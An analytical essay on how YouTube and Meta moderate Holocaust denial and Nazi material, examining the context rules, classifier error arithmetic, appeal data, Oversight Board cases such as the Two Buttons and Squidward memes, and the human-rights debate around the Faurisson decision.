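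Both he and Allsop blamed an algorithm, but YouTube told The Washington Post, in a story that NDTV republished, that a person had reviewed every video it removed in the sweep. This matches Google's description of its usual procedure, in which software flags a possible violation and a reviewer confirms it. If YouTube's statement is accurate, people approved the mistaken video removals, even if software found the videos. The statement covered only videos, so it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed Allsop's channel as a whole before closing it.

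YouTube said that errors were inevitable on such a large service and that new policies are always complicated at the start. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) found that most mistaken removals lasted only hours. But the verifiable cases are mostly those that reached journalists, and at least two of the quick reversals followed publicity, so a teacher with few subscribers may have waited much longer.

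### What a video must contain to qualify as educational

YouTube makes an exception, which it calls EDSA, for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. A reviewer first decides whether a video breaks a rule, then whether it has enough context to stay up anyway. For hateful material, that context can be condemnation, refutation, opposing views or satire.

Since June 2019, YouTube has also required context for hate speech to appear in the images or audio of the video itself. For some other subjects, a title or description can be enough. YouTube's example in 2019 was footage of a hateful protest titled "Footages from the rally". It would remove this video, but might allow the same footage with a news report's commentary explaining the circumstances.

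YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020) applies this to the Second World War. A documentary may include speeches by Nazi leaders if it provides historical context and does not aim to support their views. It must also be clear to the viewer that its creator is not promoting the hateful material.

An unedited newsreel of Goebbels speaking fails this test because the only voice on it is his, and he is promoting Nazism. Allsop thought his purpose was obvious from the rest of his channel, but YouTube now tells users that it may disregard channel descriptions, tags and comments because viewers do not always see them. The current hate speech policy does allow historical footage of an event such as the war if it "doesn't promote violence or hatred", which protects a film of soldiers landing in Normandy but not a Nazi leader's speech.

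YouTube requires context in the video itself mainly because other websites can embed a video without its description, so a viewer may see Goebbels without the teacher's explanation. Also, if a title were enough, a neo-Nazi could upload the same speech, call it "History lesson" and keep it online. A spoken introduction is harder to fake, because explaining on camera that Goebbels was lying undermines the propaganda.

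These are good reasons, but the requirement puts the burden on honest users, who may not know about it. Allsop could have added a ten-second caption to each clip. A teacher who wants pupils to examine an unaltered source would have to accept the caption, and archives with thousands of films would have far more work. Allsop supported a crackdown on hate speech, but argued that teachers have to show pupils real examples of the rhetoric to warn them about it.

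YouTube applied the same test to Fischer in January 2021, under a different rule. He had filmed a crowd watching Donald Trump's speech before the attack on the US Capitol. The video's title named the event, but YouTube removed the video because the footage did not include opposing views or sufficient context. YouTube later called a second suspension of his advertising "over-enforcement", but maintained that the video broke its rules.

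The wrongful removals of 2019 had different causes. DenyingHistoryTalk and Rational Disconnect refuted false claims in the videos themselves, as the exception requires. If reviewers removed those videos, they misapplied the rule, perhaps because they watched only the opening clips. Facebook later made a similar mistake with a meme that criticised denial. The reviewer who removed Allsop's Goebbels clip may have applied the rule correctly. YouTube restored the clip, which suggests that it had not meant to remove such material, but it kept that requirement.

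Whatever the context, YouTube bans footage of a deadly attack that the perpetrator filmed, if it shows weapons, violence or injured victims. Read literally, this rule would bar a lesson from showing film that the killers took of a massacre during the Holocaust, however well the teacher explained it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The earlier example of a million posts helps explain why so many legitimate videos reach reviewers. If those posts were YouTube videos about the war, the same classifier would flag 9,000 denial videos and 19,800 legitimate ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct.

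A classifier is much more likely to wrongly flag an interview with a denier, a rebuttal that quotes one or a speech by Hitler than a film about tank engines. Suppose 40,000 of the legitimate videos contain such material and all the wrong flags fall on them. The classifier would then flag about half of the videos that teach people about Nazism and denial, even though its error rate across all legitimate videos is only 2%.

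If human reviewers then checked all 28,800 flagged videos at ten minutes each, the work would take 4,800 hours. If they correctly removed 95% of the flagged denial videos and wrongly removed 10% of the legitimate ones, they would remove 8,550 denial videos and 1,980 legitimate ones, so 81% of removals would be right. The 450 denial videos they missed would stay up, along with the 1,000 that the classifier never flagged.

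But this assumes the rule lets reviewers keep every legitimate video. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged videos, 9,900, are unedited Nazi speeches that teachers and archives uploaded with an explanation only in the title. Reviewers who follow YouTube's rule would remove all of them, along with 10% of the other 9,900.

A narrower rule that banned only denial would help here. Hitler's 1933 speech on becoming chancellor cannot deny the Holocaust, which had not happened yet. If YouTube removed a clip of it, the company must have applied another part of its hate speech policy, such as the ban on promoting Nazi ideology. Under the narrower rule, if the classifier no longer flagged the speeches, reviewers would have 18,900 videos to check instead of 28,800.

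| Illustrative set-up | Denial videos removed | Denial videos missed | Legitimate videos removed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| With reviewers, unedited speeches forbidden | 8,550 | 1,450 | 10,890 | 44% |
| With reviewers, only denial forbidden | 8,550 | 1,450 | 990 | 90% |

The narrower rule would also let neo-Nazis upload Hitler's speeches for other admirers to enjoy, a drawback missing from the table, which counts only denial. Even with better reviewers, YouTube would have to decide whether removing those uploads is worth losing the teachers' copies.

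Beirich was surprised to learn that YouTube had been working on the policy for about a year. "If it was that long, why were there these basic errors?" she asked. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company tests new rules. Its most experienced moderators try out the draft guidelines on sample material. If they apply the guidelines accurately enough, hundreds of other moderators with different languages and levels of experience try them too. Such a test should catch guidelines that moderators misunderstand, so it might have saved DenyingHistoryTalk. It would not necessarily have saved Allsop's clips, because moderators can agree on how to apply a rule that excludes history lessons.

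### Removals and appeals since 2019

YouTube removed about 11 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026 for breaking its Community Guidelines, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). It removed more than 20.7 million in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. These totals cover every kind of violation, from child safety to scams.

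The most detailed appeal figures come from a single quarter, which Google had online in March 2025:

- YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos.
- Users appealed against 482,453 removals, about 5% of that total.
- YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, 15% of those appealed and under 1% of those removed.

The 15% is not an error rate for all removals. People probably appeal more often when they think they have a good case, which would push the rate up. But many wrongly treated users never appeal. Allsop, for example, received several automated warnings about his clips in the weeks before YouTube closed his channel. He meant to contest each one but was busy preparing his students for exams.

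Nobody can use YouTube's published figures to check the removals of June 2019. YouTube first published appeal results in early 2020 (Tubefilter, 2020) and corrected them a few months later because it had counted some removals as reinstatements. The totals also don't separate denial from other hate speech. In the last three months of 2020, YouTube removed more than 97,000 videos and 46 million comments for hate speech of all kinds.

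European law now requires more detail. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025, when YouTube took 3,673,287 actions against hateful or abusive content in the EU. Across all its rules, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints and upheld 193,764. Most of the reversals concerned restrictions on advertising income, the penalty Fischer suffered, so the total is a poor measure of wrongful removals.

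Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the same six months, these bodies decided 12 YouTube cases on their merits and ruled against the company in all of them, but YouTube carried out none of the decisions. A user can therefore win an outside appeal and still not get a video back. Twelve cases are far too few to estimate how often YouTube is wrong.

There is also evidence that platforms remove too little. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, reviewed 1,400 decisions by YouTube, Facebook and other platforms to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It overturned 70% of them in the year to March 2026, Euronews (2026) reports. These were disputed cases, so the rate for all reported posts may be much lower.

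## Two wrongful removals: the Two Buttons meme and the Goebbels quotation

YouTube publishes how many removals it reverses but not why its reviewers got them wrong, whereas the Oversight Board gives reasons for its decisions. In two 2021 decisions, the Board ordered Facebook to restore posts that had repeated forbidden material to criticise it.

### A joke about Turkey's two positions

On 24 December 2020, an American user posted a cartoon in the comments on a public Facebook page about religion. It was a version of a popular meme in which a sweating man cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the man's face with the Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", and the other read "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The user put a "thinking face" emoji before the picture.

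Both statements are false. Starting in 1915, the Ottoman Empire deported and massacred its Armenian population. The statements also contradict each other, because the Armenians cannot have deserved a massacre that never happened. The joke is that the Turkish government wants to use both excuses anyway.

According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*, a user in Sri Lanka reported the comment as hate speech, and two moderators reviewed it in quick succession. The first thought it broke the hate speech rules, but the second chose a different rule, against "cruel and insensitive" content that mocks victims of serious harm. Facebook removed the comment and gave the second moderator's reason.

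When the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal but decided that the hate speech rules were the right ground after all. It did not tell the user that the reason had changed. It later told the Board that the rule on cruelty, the original ground, did not apply because the meme did not name or show a real victim.

### The rule and its exceptions

Facebook objected to only one of the buttons. Its hate speech rules forbade claiming that all members of an ethnic group are criminals, including terrorists. It classed the other statement, "The Armenian Genocide is a lie", as a negative generalisation but not a direct attack on Armenians, and its ban on denial covered only the Holocaust. Someone who sincerely posted only that statement would have been within the rules, yet Facebook removed a post that made fun of it.

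Facebook's rules made an exception for people who share someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. But they had to "clearly indicate their intent", and Facebook could remove a post if the intent was unclear. Facebook argued that the exception did not apply to the meme because the sweating figure might be condemning the two statements or embracing them.

Facebook also had an exception for satire that did not appear in its public rules. It had once made a broader exception for humour, but dropped it after a civil rights audit in July 2020. It told the Board that it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked for moderation at its scale. The remaining satire exception covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity intended to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. Facebook had disclosed this exception in the audit report, where few users would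 have looked.

### How the Board divided

The majority of the Board judged the meme as a whole rather than each button separately. People commonly use this format to point out a contradiction, not to endorse either option. The Turkish flag identified the target, and people often use the thinking face emoji sarcastically. The user also told the Board that the comment was about "the irony of a particular historical event". The majority concluded that the exception for condemning hate covered the comment, and that the satire exception could too.

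The Board then applied the three-part test from human rights law, which requires a limit on speech to be clear in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Facebook failed the first part by giving the user the wrong reason for the removal. It met the second because protecting Armenians from discrimination is a legitimate aim.

On the third part, the majority found that the removal did not protect Armenians, because the comment took their side. It also gave weight to Turkey's restrictions on this subject. Turkish courts had convicted Hrant Dink, a journalist of Armenian origin, of demeaning "Turkish identity" in his writing, and an assassin killed him in 2007.

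The minority found the user's intent unclear. They thought the user might agree with both statements and had not properly explained the joke. They argued that, whatever the intent, the words could damage the self-respect of people whose ancestors suffered the genocide and increase the risk of discrimination and violence. They accepted that satire is ambiguous, but thought its target should be clear. Here, they said, it could be either the Turkish government or the Armenians.

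The minority's reading is hard to defend if you know the meme's format. A person who sincerely held the Turkish government's position would have little reason to show Turkey sweating over which excuse to use. But a reader who has never seen the format may notice only two insults to Armenians. The majority accepted that some people would misread the meme, but did not think this put Armenians at greater risk.

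### A quotation without comment

In October 2020 another user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, Nazi Germany's propaganda minister. According to the quotation, there is no point in appealing to intellectuals, arguments should appeal to emotion and instinct, and truth matters less than tactics and psychology. The post contained only the quotation and Goebbels's name, with no picture, Nazi symbol or comment.

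The user had posted the same text two years earlier, and it stayed up because nobody reported it and Facebook's software did not detect it. In 2020 Facebook's "memory" function, which shows people their old posts, prompted the user to share it again. Again nobody reported it, but this time Facebook removed it.

Facebook applied its rule against praising or supporting "dangerous individuals and organizations". It had designated the Nazi party as a hate organisation in 2009, and Goebbels was on its list of dangerous individuals. Facebook treated any quotation attributed to a person on the list, accurate or not, as support for that person unless the user made another purpose explicit.

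An ordinary user could not have known about this requirement. Facebook's public rules contained a similar one for symbols but not for quotations, and the company kept the list of names secret. It also did not tell the user which rule the post had broken.

The Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) sets out the evidence that Facebook disregarded. The user wanted to compare Donald Trump's presidency with the Nazi regime, and friends who commented seemed to understand this. The user's location and the date also mattered, because an American election campaign was under way. The quotation did not promote Nazi ideology or endorse the regime's crimes. Facebook acknowledged that the comments indicated the user did not mean to praise Goebbels, but said its reviewers looked only at the post.

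There are practical reasons for such a limit. If software catches a post within seconds, nobody has commented on it yet, and a reviewer with a long queue cannot read every discussion. The Board accepted that a company moderating on this scale may have to remove some posts because they lack context. But in this case the comments existed, and a reviewer could have considered the date and the user's location without reading them.

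### Why a demand for clear intent penalises irony

Facebook expected both users to remove any doubt about what they meant. This is a small burden for someone who speaks literally. For example, a teacher who shares a denier's leaflet can write "every claim here is false" above it without weakening the point.

Irony depends on the reader noticing that the speaker does not mean the words. The majority in the Two Buttons case thought that satire would be less effective if people had to declare their intent. Allusion has the same problem. The user who posted the Goebbels quotation did not state the comparison with Trump, and the user's friends drew it themselves. YouTube's rule that context must appear within the video creates a similar burden for a teacher who wants to show an unedited newsreel.

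Both posts were in English, but a reviewer could understand every word and still miss the point. The reviewer had to recognise the meme's format and know Turkey's position on the genocide to understand the first post, and connect the quotation with an election to understand the second. A reviewer from another region may miss even more in posts that use local slang or refer to local politics. In a later case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to test whether reviewers' location affects how well they distinguish hate speech from speech that opposes it.

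Platforms can remove a post even when the user explains why they shared it. The Oversight Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023) describes four more removals under the same rule. Each user had shared a version of the saying, also attributed to Goebbels, that a lie told often enough becomes the truth. Their captions related it to false information in politics today. Meta restored the posts only after the Board asked about them.

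Four appeals are too few to show how often Meta makes this mistake. But these users had supplied the context that was missing in 2020, and Meta still removed their posts. A clear statement of intent helps only if the reviewer or classifier takes it into account.

### What the Board recommended and what Meta did

The two decisions contain eight recommendations, which Meta was free to decline.

| Case | Recommendation | What Meta did |
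|---|---|---|
| Goebbels quotation | Always tell users which rule they broke | Fixed the error in this case and began giving more specific reasons for hate speech removals |
| Goebbels quotation | Define "praise" and "support", and explain how to make intent clear | Published an explanation |
| Goebbels quotation | Publish the list of dangerous individuals and organisations, or at least examples | Declined in 2021 |
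| Two Buttons | If the rule changes on appeal, tell the user and allow another appeal | Declined in 2022 |
| Two Buttons | Publish the satire exception | Published it in November 2021 |
| Two Buttons | Give moderators time and local help to assess satire, and encourage them to pass on doubtful cases | Wrote guidance for specialist teams |
| Two Buttons | Let users say in an appeal that an exception applies | Let users add context to any appeal from 2023 |
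| Two Buttons | Give these appeals priority for human review | Was still studying the idea in March 2022 |

In *Case on a Nazi quote*, Meta promised to explain its intent requirement but worried that more detail would help people evade the rules. Meta (2021) gave the same reason for keeping the list secret, and added that publishing it could put employees at risk. The concern about evasion is plausible for small groups that might change their names to avoid detection, but weak for Goebbels, who died in 1945. The Board had also offered to accept examples instead of the full list.

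The second appeal failed for technical reasons. Moderators could record only one violation per post, according to Meta's *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide*. Meta (2022) said that a better notice would require changes throughout its review systems and that the violation changed in only a small percentage of appeals, but it did not publish the percentage.

Publishing the satire exception was the clearest gain. Meta added it to seven sections of its rules, including those on hate speech and dangerous organisations. But in 2021 Meta said it could not immediately let ordinary moderators judge whether a post was satire, because passing on more posts could slow reviews and take attention from the most serious violations. It wrote its guidance for "escalations teams", the specialists who handle difficult posts, and a moderator who does not recognise a post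 as satire has no reason to send it to them.

Meta had also considered asking ordinary reviewers to weigh social and political context in bullying cases, but decided in December 2021 that it could not define such context consistently enough. This concern has some merit, since two moderators had disagreed about the Two Buttons meme even when applying written rules. Still, Meta's specialists routinely consider such context, so cost is part of the difficulty.

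Users can also supply the missing information when they appeal. Meta tried giving them a text box and then a drop-down menu, and reported that structured answers might make reviews more accurate. The resulting feature lets a user explain a joke to the reviewer without adding the explanation to the post. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, it dates to August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram.

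However, it helps only after the post has been removed, and only if the user appeals. People submitted more than 7.3 million appeals on the two platforms in the first 28 days of February 2024, or about 260,000 a day. Specialists can study only a small share of them.

Meta has continued to remove satire by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* concerns an Instagram post from July 2023, well after the exception became public. The post showed an invented conversation in which a user made false claims, including that Hitler did not hate Jews, and Musk replied, "Looking into this". The person who posted it wanted to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta removed the post and restored it after the Board intervened. The Board said it could not verify Meta's claim to have improved its review of satire, because the company had published no evidence. The Board also recorded this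 lack of evidence in its tracker of Meta's responses.

The wording of the hate speech exception has also changed. In *Hateful conduct*, the current version of these rules, Meta allows people to condemn or report someone else's speech "where the speaker's intention is clear". Meta no longer tells users to indicate that intention themselves, so a reviewer can more easily rely on the surrounding material. Meta may still remove a post if the reviewer is unsure of the speaker's intention.

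### Satire as an excuse for deniers

A wide satire exception would also help people who spread denial, because they could put a false claim in a cartoon and say they were joking if challenged. One user insisted in the comments on a Holocaust denial meme that its claims were "real history", and later told the Oversight Board that the meme was parody.

Meta heard a similar warning when it consulted academics, comedians, journalists and free speech advocates about satire. They said that intent is crucial but hard to assess, that the target of a joke is often a good sign of intent, and that true satire does not "punch down". Meta added that humour can be an effective way to spread hateful ideas.

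The published exception therefore requires more than an author's claim that a post is satire. It protects a post only if the forbidden material is what the post satirises, or if the author attributes that material to someone else to mock or criticise it. The Two Buttons meme meets this test because it attributes both statements to Turkey and shows that they contradict each other. A cartoon claiming that the Holocaust's documented death toll of nearly six million is impossible would fail the test if nothing in the cartoon undermined the claim.

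This test would probably satisfy the minority's demand for a clear target, though they might still disagree with the majority about whether a particular meme has one. Reviewers need context to apply the test, and the same context helps them find disguised hate. In another case, where Meta had wrongly left a post up, the Oversight Board urged the company to tell reviewers that the hate speech rules cover implicit references to protected groups. A reviewer who knows the region can recognise such a reference and can also tell when someone is making fun of it.

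## The Squidward meme: a denial post that six reports did not remove

On 23 January 2024 the Oversight Board ruled on an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust. The post stayed up after six user reports and an appeal, and Meta removed it only after the Board took the case. This was the opposite of Facebook's mistake with the Two Buttons meme and the Goebbels quotation, which it should have left up.

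### The post and the six reports

On 8 September 2020 an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble of "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". These included supposed population figures, used to argue that six million Jews could not have died, and a claim that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. In fact, Nazi Germany and its accomplices murdered nearly six million Jews, and the SS burned victims' bodies in crematoria at Auschwitz during the war.

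The speech bubble also claimed that world leaders of the time had not acknowledged the Holocaust in their memoirs. Winston Churchill's memoirs include a letter from July 1944 in which he called the persecution of Hungary's Jews probably the greatest crime in history. Even if every leader had kept silent, the evidence from the camps and the Nuremberg trial would be the same.

The user had about 10,000 followers, but the post got fewer than 500 views and fewer than 100 likes. The Board chose the case to examine why posts of this type are not removed, and to assess the ban on denial itself.

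Users reported the post for hate speech four times before Meta announced the ban on 12 October 2020 and twice afterwards.

| What happened to the report | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Software cleared or closed it | 3 | 1 |
| A human reviewer found no violation | 1 (7 October 2020) | 1 (25 May 2023) |

When a reviewer assessed the post on 7 October 2020, Meta's rules did not mention Holocaust denial, and Meta told the Board that the post broke none of them. The Board thought it broke an existing rule against mocking hate crimes, because using a cartoon character to deny the Holocaust was inherently mocking. Meta's internal instructions now list the Holocaust as an example of a hate crime. But Meta does not log changes to those instructions as it does changes to its public rules, so it is unclear whether the reviewer had that example.

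The ban was already more than two and a half years old when the reviewer left the post up on 25 May 2023, and Meta accepts that the decision was wrong. It cannot explain the mistake, because it does not require ordinary moderators to record a reason when they leave a post up. The reviewer may have taken the cartoon for a joke, failed to recognise a common denialist argument or relied on outdated training, and each of these causes would need a different remedy.

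The person who reported the post in May 2023 appealed, and software closed the appeal without human review under COVID-19 automation policies that Meta had introduced in 2020. Those policies were still in force shortly after the World Health Organization and the United States had ended their emergency declarations. The Board found this especially worrying because antisemitism had increased during the pandemic, when conspiracy theorists falsely accused Jews of spreading the virus.

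The user then went to the Board and called it "quite frankly shocking" that the post was still up. Jonathan Greenblatt of the ADL complained that Meta had waited for the Board to take the case before enforcing its own policy. The criticism is fair for this post, since the ordinary procedure had failed twice between the ban and the appeal.

### The claim of parody

After Meta removed the post, the Board invited the user to comment. The user claimed to be an "LGBT comedian" who parodied the alt-right, a loose far-right movement, to "uplift marginalized communities". If that was true, Meta might have repeated the mistake it made with the Two Buttons meme.

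Meta's satire exception requires a post to mock or criticise the false claims, and the Board found no sign that this one did. The meme repeated deniers' standard arguments, with none of the exaggeration typical of satire. The hashtags appeared to be an attempt to reach more people, and none signalled a joke. When users objected in the comments, the poster replied that the claims were "real history".

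The Board also counted the cartoon format against the user. Its researchers had found that people often use characters from children's television to get past moderation and reach a younger audience, and that Squidward appeared in several antisemitic memes. This is weaker evidence, because satirists use cartoons too. The lack of exaggeration is not conclusive either, since some satirists give deadpan imitations of their targets.

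The comment is much harder to explain away, because the user insisted that the claims were true after critics had taken them seriously. A comedian might stay in character when challenged, but whatever this user privately believed, readers saw a denial and then a confirmation of it.

In the Goebbels case, the Board had criticised Facebook for ignoring comments that pointed to a harmless purpose. Here, a comment pointed to a harmful purpose, but a moderator could have reached the right decision from the image alone, because nothing in it undermined the false claims. In the Two Buttons meme, the Turkish flag and the contradiction between the buttons undermined the meme's false claims.

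### What Meta could not measure

Meta could not tell the Board how effectively it removed Holocaust denial, because its reviewers labelled the posts they removed only as "hate speech".

An average accuracy rate for all hate speech can hide a serious problem with one rule. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions about hate speech, of which 1,000 concern denial. If they get 95% of the other decisions right but only half of those about denial, their overall accuracy is 94.55%. If they also got 95% of the denial decisions right, it would rise only to 95%. A manager watching that figure would hardly notice that reviewers were making 450 fewer mistakes about denial.

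The Board therefore recommended that Meta measure how accurately it enforces the denial rule specifically, including how often it removes legitimate posts by mistake. It thought more specific labels could also improve the training material for reviewers and classifiers. It accepted that the work would take considerable resources but considered it technically possible. After an earlier case about news coverage of the Taliban, Meta had promised to build tools to collect similar details about one of its exceptions for news reporting.

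Labels on removed posts would not be enough, though. The Squidward meme would not have received one, because the reviewer in May 2023 left it up. To find such errors, Meta would have to recheck a sample of the posts that its reviewers and software had cleared. To estimate how much denial nobody reports, it would need a very large random sample of all posts. If one post in 10,000 denied the Holocaust, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten examples.

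In the assessment the Board commissioned, researchers found fewer mentions of a neo-Nazi propaganda film and of terms such as "Holohoax". They also confirmed that posts minimising the number of Jewish victims were common, so the Squidward meme was typical of the denial on Meta's platforms.

The researchers searched only public posts that were still online, so they could not count denial in private accounts or closed groups, or posts that Meta had removed. The assessment is good evidence that Meta was missing some denial, but it is not enough to calculate an error rate.

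Outsiders may find it hard to repeat the exercise because Meta has since replaced CrowdTangle, the researchers' main tool, with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to give qualified former CrowdTangle users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it could not commit to a specific timetable.

### Old posts under a new rule

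The user posted the meme 34 days before Meta announced the ban. In Meta's view, its rules still allowed the post at that time. Under a basic principle of criminal law, a state may not punish someone for an act that was legal when they did it. The Board considered how far a similar principle protects old posts.

The Board concluded that Meta may remove the post but should not punish the user. Instagram goes on showing an old post to new readers, so the Board thought current rules should apply to it. If a user reports an old denial post after the rule has changed, or a classifier detects it, Meta should remove it without giving the author a strike, because the rules allowed the post when it was published.

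The user who posted the Squidward meme received no strike, because Meta does not usually count violations in posts more than 90 days old. The limit is four years for more severe violations. These limits protect most users from strikes for old posts, but not all. If Meta had removed the meme in November 2020 and applied the 90-day limit, the user could have received a strike for a post that predated the ban. The Board objected to such penalties but made no formal recommendation about them.

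### Whether a complete ban is justified

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but Meta has committed itself to UN principles on business and human rights, so the Board applied the three-part test to the ban. It found that the rule was clear enough and served legitimate aims, including protecting Jews from discrimination and from intimidation that would drive them off Meta's platforms, and respecting the dignity of those who died. Its members disagreed about whether the ban was necessary and proportionate.

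To pass this part of the test, a restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its aim. Instead of removing a post, Meta could add a warning label, reduce the post's distribution, geo-block it or direct readers to reliable information.

The 35 public comments the Board received also differed. The American Jewish Committee and the Brandeis Center argued that Meta's human rights responsibilities require it to remove denial. The Future of Free Speech Project wanted Meta to remove only direct incitement to violence. A legal clinic at the University of California, Irvine, asked Meta to define denial and train its reviewers better.

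The majority of the Board regarded denial as an attack on Jews. It thought a post like the Squidward meme can help create a hostile environment that causes profound pain and excludes people. It considered labels and similar measures useful, but not enough to fully protect Jews from discrimination and violence. The majority also noted that Meta makes exceptions to the ban for condemnation, awareness-raising, satire and newsworthy posts.

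But its members disagreed about the legal basis. Some thought that a legally proven fact cannot be a matter of opinion when lies about it directly harm other people's rights. They relied on a French case from the 1990s.

### What the Faurisson case decided

Robert Faurisson was a French literature professor who denied that Nazi Germany had used gas chambers to kill people. In 1991 a Paris court convicted him under the Gayssot Act for a magazine interview in which he called the gas chambers a "myth" and a "dishonest fabrication". The gas chambers were real, and the SS murdered Jews in them at Auschwitz and other camps. The court ordered Faurisson and the magazine's editor to pay 326,832 francs in fines and costs.

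Faurisson complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on free speech. In *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996), the committee found no violation of his rights. One member, Thomas Buergenthal, had survived Auschwitz and took no part in the decision.

The committee upheld Faurisson's conviction because his statements, in their full context, could "raise or strengthen anti-semitic feelings", and Jews have a right to live without fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism. It did not approve the Gayssot Act in general, and accepted that in other circumstances the Act might lead to decisions that breach the treaty.

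The committee's reasoning on necessity was thin. It noted that a French minister had described denial as the principal vehicle for antisemitism, and it accepted the French government's case largely because Faurisson had not rebutted it.

Two members, Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer, wrote in an opinion that Eckart Klein also signed that the Act was disproportionate because it punished denial regardless of the author's intent or whether the publication tended to incite antisemitism. They thought it also seemed to forbid honest research, but they upheld the conviction because Faurisson had singled out Jewish historians and implied that Jews had invented the gas chambers for their own purposes.

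The Squidward meme is a harder case by that standard because it disputed the death toll and the crematoria but did not openly accuse Jews of lying. The Board members who relied on *Faurisson* observed that the Gayssot Act would seemingly prohibit the meme. They are probably right, but that does not show that the committee would have accepted such a ban, because it had approved one conviction under the Act and not every use of it.

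The rest of the majority no longer considered *Faurisson* valid doctrine. They argued that a company may sometimes forbid speech that a state could not, especially if the state imposed criminal penalties. The company must explain its reasons in advance, show through a human rights analysis that the ban is necessary and proportionate, and periodically review whether it still needs the ban. In their view, the worldwide rise in antisemitism and antisemitic violence showed that Meta's ban met these conditions.

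It makes sense to distinguish between states and companies, because a French court can imprison a denier, while Meta deletes a post that its author can publish elsewhere. But these members' own standard requires the company to justify the ban, and they relied on evidence that the Board had gathered. Meta also cannot properly review whether it still needs the ban if it does not know how much denial it removes or how many legitimate posts it removes by mistake.

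### The minority's objection

The minority condemned denial and agreed that platforms should address it, but thought Meta had not justified a ban. It relied first on General Comment 34, the free speech guidance that the same UN committee adopted in 2011. The committee wrote that laws penalising "opinions about historical facts" are incompatible with the treaty, which does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions about the past. The minority added that Michael O'Flaherty, who led the drafting, had confirmed in 2012 that the guidance effectively overruled *Faurisson*.

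O'Flaherty's view deserves weight, but the text is less decisive. The committee cites *Faurisson* as a case about "memory-laws" in a footnote to the passage on historical facts, but it does not reject its earlier decision. It cites the case in another footnote to support protecting members of a religious community. The passage still allows restrictions that meet the treaty's usual conditions, such as those that protect other people's rights. It might therefore allow a law against attacking Jews by denying the Holocaust, though it would not allow one against being wrong about history.

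The majority described Meta's rule as the latter kind. But Meta forbids all Holocaust denial, whether or not a particular post attacks anyone. In *Faurisson*, committee member Rajsoomer Lallah had raised the same problem with the Gayssot Act. He wrote that the French parliament had assumed that denial is always antisemitic instead of leaving the question to the courts. Meta has a practical reason for a simple rule, since its moderators review too many posts to examine each one closely, but that does not show that every post the rule covers is an attack.

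The minority's other main authority was *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) by the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. The committee recommended that states make genocide denial a crime if it clearly constitutes incitement to racial violence or hatred, but added that opinions about historical facts should not be "prohibited or punished". Meta's ban, which does not require incitement, is hard to reconcile with that last statement.

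Elsewhere, though, the same committee advised states to reserve criminal law for serious cases of racist speech and to deal with lesser ones by other means. It also recognised that speakers may use indirect language to disguise their targets. Both points give the majority some support, because deleting a post is much milder than a prosecution, and a denier can attack Jews without naming them.

The committee listed factors for deciding whether speech is criminal, including its content, the political climate, the speaker's position and the size of the audience. By these measures, the Squidward meme would make a weak criminal case, because Meta did not consider its author a public figure and fewer than 500 people saw it. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention's *Combating Holocaust and Genocide Denial* (2022) likewise warns that only "the most serious cases" of denial can amount to incitement.

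The minority's best argument was that Meta had not shown why removal was the least intrusive way to prevent likely near-term harms such as discrimination or violence. A UN expert on free expression had said that companies should publicly demonstrate that their restrictions are necessary and proportionate. If Meta could not do so, the minority said, it should admit that its rules depart from UN standards and publicly justify the difference.

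The dispute depends partly on which harm the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose Meta had left the meme up with a link to the correct death toll and stopped recommending it. A pupil who came across it might learn more than if Meta had deleted it. But a Jewish user whose grandparents died at Auschwitz would still see a cartoon character treating their murder as a hoax, and correcting the false claim would not remove that insult.

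If the aim is to correct ignorance, the minority is right that Meta should first show that labels and links do not work. Removal is easier to defend as a way to keep Jews from encountering such attacks, although geo-blocking or reduced distribution might sometimes be enough. The link to violence is the hardest to prove for a single post with so few readers. The majority can reply that many small posts together create a hostile environment, but without figures from Meta nobody can tell how much the ban has reduced such posts.

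### Meta's response to the recommendations

The Board recommended that Meta measure the accuracy of its enforcement against denial and confirm publicly whether it had ended all its COVID-19 automation policies. Meta answered both recommendations in its *Holocaust Denial Post*, which it updated on 21 March 2024.

Meta agreed to the first recommendation in part. It said it would analyse enforcement against denial in a few representative markets and send the results to the Board. It did not promise to publish them, and the Board had not made publication a condition.

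Meta also explained that it measures denial together with other "harmful stereotypes" because giving them all the same label improves its classifiers. That is plausible, since a classifier may learn better from a large mixed set of examples than from a small specialised one. But Meta could keep the shared label for training and let reviewers add a second one to measure denial separately.

In the same response, Meta defined denial as including content that casts doubt on or minimises the number of victims or the methods of killing. This definition is more precise than the phrase "Holocaust denial" in Meta's 2022 rule and clearly covers the Squidward meme. It does not mention shifting the blame for the genocide, which the 2020 wording on distortion would have covered.

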